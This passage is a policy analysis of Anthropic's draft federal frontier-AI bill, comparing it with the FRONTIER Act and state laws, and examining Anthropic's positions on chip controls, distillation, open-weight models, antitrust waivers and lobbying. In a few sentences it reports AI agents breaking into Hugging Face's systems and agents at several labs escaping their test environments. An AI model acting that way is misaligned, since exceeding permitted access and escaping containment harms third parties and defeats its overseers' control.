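Cimino agreed it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds. Mowshowitz, who wants them lower, grants that they were always a compromise between industry and people worried about catastrophe. He thinks the balance of power has changed since legislators agreed on them, and cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. Nobody died in that incident, so unless the damage somehow exceeded $1 billion, Commerce could not have relied on what the agents did and would have had to prove that they threatened something much worse.

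### The judge's part

Commerce would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order, since it could not issue one itself. The News International places that court in Washington, D.C. Commerce would have to make a detailed case that the model was dangerous, and according to Hashim, this case had to be separate from anything the independent evaluator had said. The court would then decide every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator.

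Those two words make a large difference in a technical dispute. When a company challenges an agency's technical finding, an American court often asks only whether the agency considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion. Under the draft, a judge would have to decide the technical question without deferring to anyone, for example whether a model's answers would help a novice grow a virus. The evaluator's opinion would carry no special weight, even if the evaluator had spent months with the model.

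The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model alone. His point is strong, although a judge could hardly forget about that harm, because Commerce would have to prove the danger before the question of an order arose. But the draft's list of harms to weigh would then give a judge who accepted the danger only reasons to refuse the order. Judges normally weigh the harm on both sides before they issue an injunction, and Anthropic could have added one line to the draft telling the court to do so.

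Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical hazards, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and offered to keep talking.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because he sees a factory accident as an ordinary danger and thinks a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. Even workplace safety law is faster than Anthropic's proposal suggests. Section 13 of the federal workplace safety statute lets the labour secretary ask a court to restrain an imminent danger and get a temporary order before the employer is told. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards.

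The choice depends partly on which mistake is worse. If officials wrongly take down every model Anthropic sells for two weeks, the company loses about $1.3 billion in revenue at the earlier annual rate, and its customers lose a service they may rely on. If a court wrongly leaves a model up for two weeks, the loss could be much larger and may be irreversible. But officials who can take models down without asking a judge can also threaten to, and a company may give in without a court ever hearing about the threat. Mowshowitz takes this danger of abuse seriously but still thinks the draft put Anthropic's business interests first.

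A good bill could protect companies from long arbitrary bans without making the public wait for a trial. It might let Commerce suspend a model for a few days, require a hearing before the suspension ends, and require the judge to give the evaluator's findings real weight. Anthropic's worry about political abuse justifies a role for the courts, but it does not explain why the judge should give no deference to the evaluator, who is not a politician and whom the company chose.

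### State laws and the fixed rulebook

The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including the main parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would probably also have overridden much of SB 813 and AB 1405, two California laws on audits and independent safety assessments that Governor Newsom had recently signed, according to IAPP. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was among the draft's public critics.

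States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers. People harmed by a model could still have sued under state common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Cimino also said that the text favoured the states wherever it was ambiguous.

The draft resembled FRONTIER on these points, as Hashim acknowledges. The important difference is that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A victim could have sued for damages after a disaster, but a state judge could not have ordered the developer to switch off the model beforehand. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order against a dangerous model.

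Cimino's promised revision does not clearly fix this. He said states should keep an important role in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". A state could then require every developer to be able to turn its models off, as SB 1047 would have done. But Calvin raised a separate question, whether a state court could order a developer to turn its models off.

Anthropic testified for Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028. If Congress had passed the draft before then, preemption would have cancelled the audits before they began. Anthropic can reply that every state would have gained an outside evaluator in exchange, and that the Illinois auditors only check whether a company has followed its own plan. That reply is weaker because the draft didn't require the federal evaluators to have a licence.

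Cimino defended preemption by naming two areas in which federal law already overrides state law, nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Both examples count against the draft, because in each area the states lost power to a strong federal regulator. Nobody may run a nuclear reactor in the United States without a federal licence, and a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration that a high-risk device is safe and effective before selling it. Both regulators can also write new rules as they learn more. Under Anthropic's draft, the states would give way to a department that could not license anybody and would have to go to court to stop a model.

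Commerce could not have tightened the rules later either, because the draft never allowed it to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have strengthened the system, and as of October 2026 it had passed no law on frontier AI safety. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, said that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, "the least you can do" is to create federal regulation that can evolve.

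Anthropic's earlier arguments may explain the omission. The Framework had already expressed concern about official discretion, and a power to write standards gives an official broad discretion to change what every company has to do. Anthropic has also long held that the science of AI safety is too young for detailed rules.

But if the science is young, it will change, and somebody will need the authority to update the rules. Hashim points out that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, might arrive in 2027. A company that thinks this could happen within about a year has little reason to want the safety rules of 2026 fixed in statute. Cimino suggested that Anthropic would deal with some of the other complaints in later proposals.

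### One dangerous model under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer releases a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a contagious pathogen. The company admits this but says its filters catch dangerous requests. An outside researcher tells the Commerce Department that users will soon get around the filters, and officials believe the researcher.

Under Anthropic's draft, the developer has already chosen and paid an evaluator, which has certified itself. If the evaluator trusts the filters, it has no imminent risk to report. Officials can still petition the court, but they have to explain the danger without much access to the model, since the evaluator is probably the government's only source of information from inside the company. The developer's engineers will know far more about the filters than anyone at Commerce. The developer's lawyers can add that the threat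 is not imminent because growing a pathogen takes months. If the judge agrees, the model stays available, and no state court may suspend it on the same grounds.

If instead the evaluator thinks the filters will fail, it has to tell Commerce within 72 hours. That is better than having no evaluator, but Commerce still has to build its own case, and the judge still doesn't have to defer to the evaluator's warning. Cimino said the aim was for Commerce to go to court with an independent evaluator's assessment supporting its case. Under the text as Hashim describes it, that assessment would help less than Cimino implied.

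FRONTIER would do more at the beginning and end of this story. The evaluator would be licensed and have standards to meet, so it would be more likely to test the filters properly and would risk its licence if it did not. The June draft behind the bill also provided for fines of up to $1 million a day, which would give the developer a modest reason to follow the safety requirements. If federal action failed, a state court could still consider suspending the model, because FRONTIER lacks Anthropic's clause against that. But FRONTIER would override the state frontier laws too, and a developer could obey every rule and still have a dangerous model on the market.

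As of October 2026, California law would have required the developer to publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessment. A company that published both honestly might owe nothing, and the penalty for even a serious violation would be at most $1 million. The Illinois audits had not started. A state attorney general could ask a judge to stop the model under general law, perhaps as a public nuisance, but it is hard to predict how a judge would respond to such a new claim.

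The federal government, however, could have acted within days. In June it had used export controls to get two Anthropic models withdrawn without first convincing a judge. So a determined administration had more power over this model under existing law than the court procedure in Anthropic's draft would have given it. Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about whether the draft would have reduced that power. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every agency and official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Cimino said that it did not replace the government's national security powers or its export controls.

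If Cimino is right, the draft would have added a slow federal procedure to an existing fast one, and only the states and other federal agencies would have lost powers. Hashim's claim that the bill arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today would then be true for a state judge but probably not for Commerce.

### Where the draft was stronger than FRONTIER

The draft was better than FRONTIER in three areas. Hashim thinks the draft was a large step backwards overall, but says it had good provisions on the security measures that AI companies must take. The draft also dealt with containment failures, in which an AI system escapes the isolated computers where its developer runs it, and with the risks of automated AI research.

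Each of these clauses would have put duties on Anthropic. LawAI (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious containment failures in the weeks before 24 August, so Anthropic was proposing rules for a kind of accident it had just had. Automated research is an equally sensitive subject for Anthropic, which, according to the Center for AI Safety, presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. A company that wanted only to reduce its obligations would have left both subjects out, especially since FRONTIER handled them less well and nobody would have blamed Anthropic for following it.

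Timing accounts for part of the difference. Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft in June and introduced FRONTIER in July, so most of their work came before the summer's accidents. Anthropic was circulating its text after the accidents, which makes its weaker clauses harder to excuse. Once agents had broken out of their test environments at several companies, the case for a quick way to shut a model down was stronger than it had been in June.

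### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear an unchecked Commerce Department. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities changed the debate in Washington. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos, apparently because it feared that the wrong people would gain its cyber capabilities. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July.

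Within a few months the government had gone from a request to a voluntary scheme to compulsion, and Congress had passed no law on how officials should make such decisions. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay from that June about Anthropic and the government, begins with an imagined country that has no drug regulator. A drug company there announces a cancer cure that becomes lethal at a slightly higher dose, and says it will restrict who can have it. Alarmed officials there have no established procedure and must improvise.

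The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A company with annual revenue of $33.2 billion takes in about $1.7 billion in that time, but Anthropic lost only part of that because it had other models to sell. The damage to trust may have mattered more. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to take models down quickly, calls this use of the power terrible and ad hoc. He thinks it permanently damaged relations with American allies and the reputation of American technology as something customers can rely on.

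Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government that had targeted it. He quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The June events fit this reading, since Anthropic had just lost its best products to a Commerce Department order and would naturally want a judge to hear the evidence next time.

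But Anthropic had the idea of a court requirement before the withdrawal. It published the Framework on 10 June, two days before the order, and one of several options there was to limit the agency by requiring it to go to court. The bill that reached congressional offices contained that requirement and not the stronger option of letting the agency act by itself. The withdrawal may well explain that choice, though the White House's request about Mythos had already given Anthropic cause for concern in the spring.

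The June order came from Commerce under export controls, which Cimino says the draft would have left alone. If so, Commerce could have issued the same kind of order again, which also counts against the view that Anthropic wrote the draft to prevent one. Anthropic might have hoped that a formal court procedure would make officials embarrassed to use the export-control route, or that a judge would one day decide that Congress had meant the new procedure to replace it. But that would be weak protection, and a company concerned only with protecting itself would have asked for an explicit ban.

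### Which clauses served Anthropic

Anthropic would have benefited most clearly from the bill's limits on who could stop a model. State courts and legislatures, and federal agencies other than Commerce, would have lost any power to suspend a model for catastrophic risk. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge who deferred to no one and whose instructions mentioned only the harm from stopping a model. These clauses would have protected OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, but Anthropic was still asking for its own legal protection. Court review can also protect the public from an administration that punishes companies it dislikes. That justifies some of the protection, but not the one-sided list of harms or the ban on state suspensions.

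Preemption would also have helped Anthropic, since following one set of reporting rules costs less than following three or more. It could have helped more later, as states passed stricter laws than California's. The fixed federal rules would have protected the company from both those laws and new federal standards.

It is less obvious that Anthropic gained from weak evaluators. If its safety practices are as good as it says, it should have wanted strict evaluators, because they would embarrass its competitors more. Lenient ones would mostly help careless companies. Anthropic may have wanted less trouble for itself, or it may have doubted that any government department knew enough to license evaluators. The clauses on security, containment and automated research would have cost it money and limited its freedom, which is good evidence that the draft was more than an attempt to escape regulation.

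The private draft compares badly with what Anthropic supported in public. The published Framework offered a choice between stronger and weaker versions of several measures. The draft took a weak version of blocking, and on evaluators it fell below what Anthropic had publicly suggested. Mowshowitz answers the defence that this was only a compromise by arguing that a company circulates a bill because it is willing to see it become law. He thinks the terms were not good, and he would now reject a compromise of this kind even if they were.

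In his December 2026 post on X, Amodei admitted that the text had been too broad on preemption and said that he had not read it. That he hadn't read it is easy to believe, since his company was about to sell shares to the public, and it makes it less likely that he personally planned to weaken the law. But the admission is awkward, because he says he wrote most of Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 himself in 2024, when one state's law was at stake, and this draft was about the law for the whole country. It also doesn't excuse the company, whose federal affairs team gave the text to Congress and whose spokesperson called its contents sensible.

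His own public position has since moved away from the draft. The principles he published on 30 November are stricter on blocking and leave more to the states. Anthropic had not published a revised bill by early December. In October, Cimino firmly promised to change the language on preemption, but he promised only further discussion of the court procedure and the thresholds.

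## Which of Anthropic's requests would hold back its competitors?

Most of the safety rules Anthropic has requested would bind Anthropic too. Its requests about chips, copied models and open-weight models would mainly burden other companies, so they are more relevant than SB 53 to whether Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs. Amodei has also asked the government to let AI companies discuss safety together, which could lead to a joint slowdown that restrains Anthropic but protects its lead.

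### Chips for China

Amodei has long wanted the United States to keep its best AI chips out of China. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that he called for technological sanctions, particularly after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek stunned Silicon Valley with an advanced model. His June 2026 essay proposed that the United States and its allies tighten chip controls together, according to a summary by Fudan University. In a position paper of 27 July 2026, he asked for a ban on selling China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and for a crackdown on smuggling.

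The controls work by making training slower. Models generally improve as developers use more computing power to train them, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a company with 100,000 chips finishes a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company with 10,000 needs 289 days, and by then its competitor could have trained several newer models. Chinese factories make some AI chips, but Amodei argues that they cannot make enough for China to overtake the United States.

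His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army. A shortage of chips would hinder its training, whereas rules about products sold in America would not apply to it. That is a strong reason to prefer chip controls to most other measures against China.

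It is just as easy to argue that chip export controls serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Chinese developers compete with Claude, often by giving their models away. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reprinted, includes the company's $500 billion of deals for computing power and its team designing its own chips. Chips that can't be sold to China can go to buyers elsewhere, so the controls might get Anthropic more chips or a lower price.

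Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Other opponents cite the rapid progress of Chinese models as evidence that clever engineers can get around a chip shortage. Anthropic answered in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that this progress depends in significant part on skills copied from American models. That may be true, but it is convenient for Anthropic, because it turns every Chinese success into another argument for controls. Anthropic published counts of the conversations Chinese companies had with Claude, but no measure of how much those conversations improved their models.

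OpenAI would gain about as much as Anthropic from weaker Chinese competitors, yet Mowshowitz writes that it is ceasing to support the chip export controls. Commercial advantage alone therefore does not explain why Anthropic still supports them, although OpenAI may care more about pleasing Nvidia or the White House. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, but in November Amodei still wanted to keep the chip controls while the United States sought China's cooperation on safety.

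Anthropic's response to a Chinese offer to accept verifiable limits on military AI would be better evidence of its motives. A company worried about security should then be willing to discuss looser controls, while one worried about sales would resist them whatever China offered. It would also help to know whether Anthropic wants the same limits for authoritarian governments that might become large customers or investors, since Amodei says the danger is not confined to China.

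### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy it through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) barred service to any business more than half owned by companies based in China or another country where Anthropic does not sell. A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Chinese company, for example, would lose access.

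Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first such limit by an American AI company. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the limit could affect. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the lost revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%.

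That is a real sacrifice. Anthropic could have lobbied for chip controls without making it, so it is decent evidence that the company's leaders believe what they say about China. But the notice also gave a commercial reason, which was that Chinese-owned firms could use Claude to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and allied countries. If cutting off these customers had kept competitors from copying Claude, Anthropic might have earned the money back.

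### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude without permission. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

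The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. So Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is valuable training material. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that it traced each campaign with high confidence and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying logs.

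Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. This case is fairly easy to judge, because an honest customer would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts. It is harder to judge a small American developer that openly pays for Claude and trains a model on some of the answers.

Anthropic has been vague about the law it wants. In February it called for a coordinated response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. In July, Amodei asked for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" and said any legal measures should be targeted. That could mean sanctions on particular Chinese companies or stricter identity checks by cloud providers. In 2024, though, Anthropic asked California to drop similar checks from SB 1047.

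The security argument is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that copying lets China partly make up for its shortage of chips. Amodei claims that copying can bring China to within a few months of the United States, but not that it can put China ahead.

However, the three companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, coding and ability to use software tools, which are what Anthropic's customers pay for. A Chinese developer that copies these abilities and releases the result for anyone to download competes with Claude at a price Anthropic cannot match. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reports that businesses with high AI bills are looking more at open models. If the United States managed to stop distillation, the next cheap model would probably arrive later or be worse, and some of those businesses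 would keep paying for Claude.

A model that is good at coding is also good at hacking, so Anthropic's security and business motives are hard to separate. The scope of a law it proposes would be better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. A law against large-scale fraud by companies under hostile governments would fit the security argument. If Anthropic also wanted to stop an American start-up from using Claude's answers to train a harmless customer-service model, it would be protecting its business.

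### What Anthropic wants for open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came close to the best American models, and US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July much of the technology industry, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

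Critics took Anthropic's refusal as a sign that it wanted to shut out its competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, lists restrictions on open-source models as the first pillar of Amodei's plans. It compares regulatory capture in general to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can reach the market.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. In his position paper, he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He conceded that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition, but said it would do nothing for security because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It counts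 in his favour that he rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly, though he would deserve more credit if he had done so before the rest of the industry instead of three days later.

He does want mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

The letter's signatories admit that a developer cannot take an open-weight model back once people have downloaded it. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent researchers will find flaws a single company would miss, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei agrees that open models widen access and increase competition in some uses, but he doubts that they help defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where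 someone might make a virus quickly but a vaccination campaign takes years. Both sides are making predictions, and he is right that tests would be better than assumptions.

A test that is the same for every developer can still favour closed models. Suppose Anthropic and an open-weight developer each have a model that could help a novice make a pathogen if it had no safeguards. Anthropic keeps its model on its own systems, where it can block dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. The open-weight developer can train its model to refuse, but users can remove that training. If the regulator tests each model with its safeguards in place, but assumes that downloaders will remove those on the open model, Anthropic passes and the open-weight developer fails. Both fail if the regulator tests what the models can do without safeguards.

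So the details of the test could determine whether there are any powerful open-weight models, even though nobody had voted for a ban. That result might be correct, because the open model in this example is more dangerous to release, but it would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm that analysed the position paper, finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but adds that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors from getting the same capabilities.

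Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Without that agreement, an American regulator could do little about a model published in Beijing except keep it out of American products, which is very close to the ban that Amodei considers useless. In the meantime, American open-weight developers would have to comply, and foreign attackers could still download the Chinese model.

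Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Amodei also said, in a statement on American AI leadership, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. But such an exemption does not cover an open-weight developer as large as Meta.

Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion about its motives by explaining how an open-weight model would pass a safety test. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open-weight models safer. If Anthropic helped its competitors use such methods and supported a test that a safe open model could pass, a commercial motive would be a much less plausible explanation for its requests. The critics would be right, however, if Anthropic kept objecting to open models that had passed.

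### Permission to slow down together

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition. If AI companies agreed to slow down, a court might see them as a cartel holding back better products, even if they wanted to prevent a disaster.

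Anthropic raised this problem well before Amodei proposed pacing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. In his September 2026 pacing essay, Amodei suggested that the government mediate talks between AI companies, or at least allow them through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman answered that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

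On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California, and asked to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories asked for government support for a global slowdown of automated AI development. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

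The claim looks weak on the facts that Huamani reports, because a company can praise a competitor's essay without promising to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies committed themselves to something. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, asking for regulation or even seeking an antitrust exemption. So winning would not show that Anthropic's lobbying was self-serving, though the plaintiffs have identified who would lose from a slowdown if the safety case turned out to be wrong.

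Officials have been more hostile to the waiver itself. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

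Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's published request was much narrower, covering only certain conversations. If Anthropic was one of the companies asking for the broad exemption, it once again wanted more protection in private than in public.

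The safety case for a joint slowdown is that no company can slow AI development alone. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That offer is of little use if lawyers advise the companies not to discuss it. But a joint slowdown would also preserve Anthropic's lead and let the companies spend less on racing each other. Chinese developers would catch up during it unless something slowed them too. Amodei therefore has a safety reason to combine a slowdown with chip controls, but the combination would also protect Anthropic from both American and Chinese competitors.

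Antitrust specialists have long warned about such mixtures of safety and profit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that case may rule out weighing safety against competition at all. Another recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

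Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One preferred that the government regulate AI directly, arguing that the main developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies for firmer protection through safe harbours, meaning defined kinds of safety cooperation that they would promise not to challenge. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) told the same agencies that companies' sharing of future plans for prices, output or innovation should stay "highly suspect".

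That last distinction helps reconcile Altman's and Amodei's positions. Companies can probably exchange test results and accident reports under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An agreement on how fast each company may improve its models is much riskier. Amodei's pacing plan includes such an agreement, so it would eventually need more than permission for companies to talk to each other.

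Anthropic could start by requesting a business review letter, as several of the Chamber's experts recommend. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Anthropic could propose discussing dangerous test results and safeguards with its competitors, excluding prices and release dates, and inviting an official to attend. These discussions would cover most of what safety researchers need to talk about and include very little commercially useful information.

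## What do Anthropic's political spending and share prospectus show?

Every three months, American companies have to report how much they spent lobbying the federal government, which subjects they raised and which parts of the government they contacted. They don't have to report what they asked for, so a company that wants a safety bill strengthened could file the same form as one that wants it weakened.

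### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $3.13 million in 2025, according to quarterly figures collected by Legilist, a website that tracks lobbying disclosures. It reported $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and $1.97 million for the second (Quartz, 2026), which together exceed its spending in all of 2025.

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
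|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.6 million in the third quarter alone | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | Less than Anthropic |

The 2026 figures for Meta, Google and OpenAI come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For 2025, the totals for Meta and OpenAI come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, the total for Nvidia from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Google's quarterly figure from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects that hardly concern Anthropic, such as digital taxes and content moderation, so the gap between their spending and Anthropic's is probably smaller on AI alone.

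Nvidia's place in the table is uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone had overtaken the chipmaker. If so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent at most $5.1 million in the second quarter. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter and $7.5 million in the third. POGO may be including what outside lobbying firms report receiving. That would also explain why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, when the company reported $840,000. Anthropic hired one such firm that November, according to Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration*.

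These sums are small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1.97 million about every 15 minutes.

The subjects Anthropic lobbied on are more informative than the sums it spent. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names three bills on chips or export controls: the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which also deals with distillation. It also lists bills on military AI, jobs and children's online safety, and the broad headings "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and "Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Work on a federal frontier safety law would fall under those broad headings, where readers can't distinguish it from other lobbying.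 The lobbying they can identify is therefore weighted towards chips and distillation, where Anthropic's requests would mostly burden other companies. This is partly because the FRONTIER Act had no bill number until July, after the quarter had ended.

Some of the growth in spending was probably defensive. In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Congress and the White House. In the second, they also contacted the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which in June forced the company to withdraw its two best models. Both quarterly reports also list military procurement, "supply chain risk" and rules on the Defense Department's acceptable use of AI. Lobbying to keep a customer or get products back on sale is self-interested, but it isn't lobbying for regulation.

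A subject heading in a lobbying report reveals little about a company's position. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Nvidia and Anthropic both lobbied on export controls in the first quarter of 2026. The two companies want opposite things, but both have made their positions public, so nobody is misled. The draft bill, however, was not public until Politico published it. Amodei also had a private dinner with President Trump in September, where, Lansing notes, the two reportedly discussed AI regulation. Neither has made public what Amodei asked for.

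### Public First Action and Leading the Future

Anthropic has given the political group Public First Action more than five times what it reported spending on lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026. It announced a $20 million gift to the group, which Brad Carson leads, on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the group as backing congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. A second $20 million followed in late July, according to Earle (2026) in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*.

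The main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. By April it and its affiliates had disclosed $50 million in donations and claimed to have raised $125 million. The donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A separate group, run by a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, said it would spend another $100 million. Even after its second gift, Anthropic had given less than a third of what Leading the Future claimed to have raised.

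Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". There is more money on that side, but Anthropic's $40 million is an exception.

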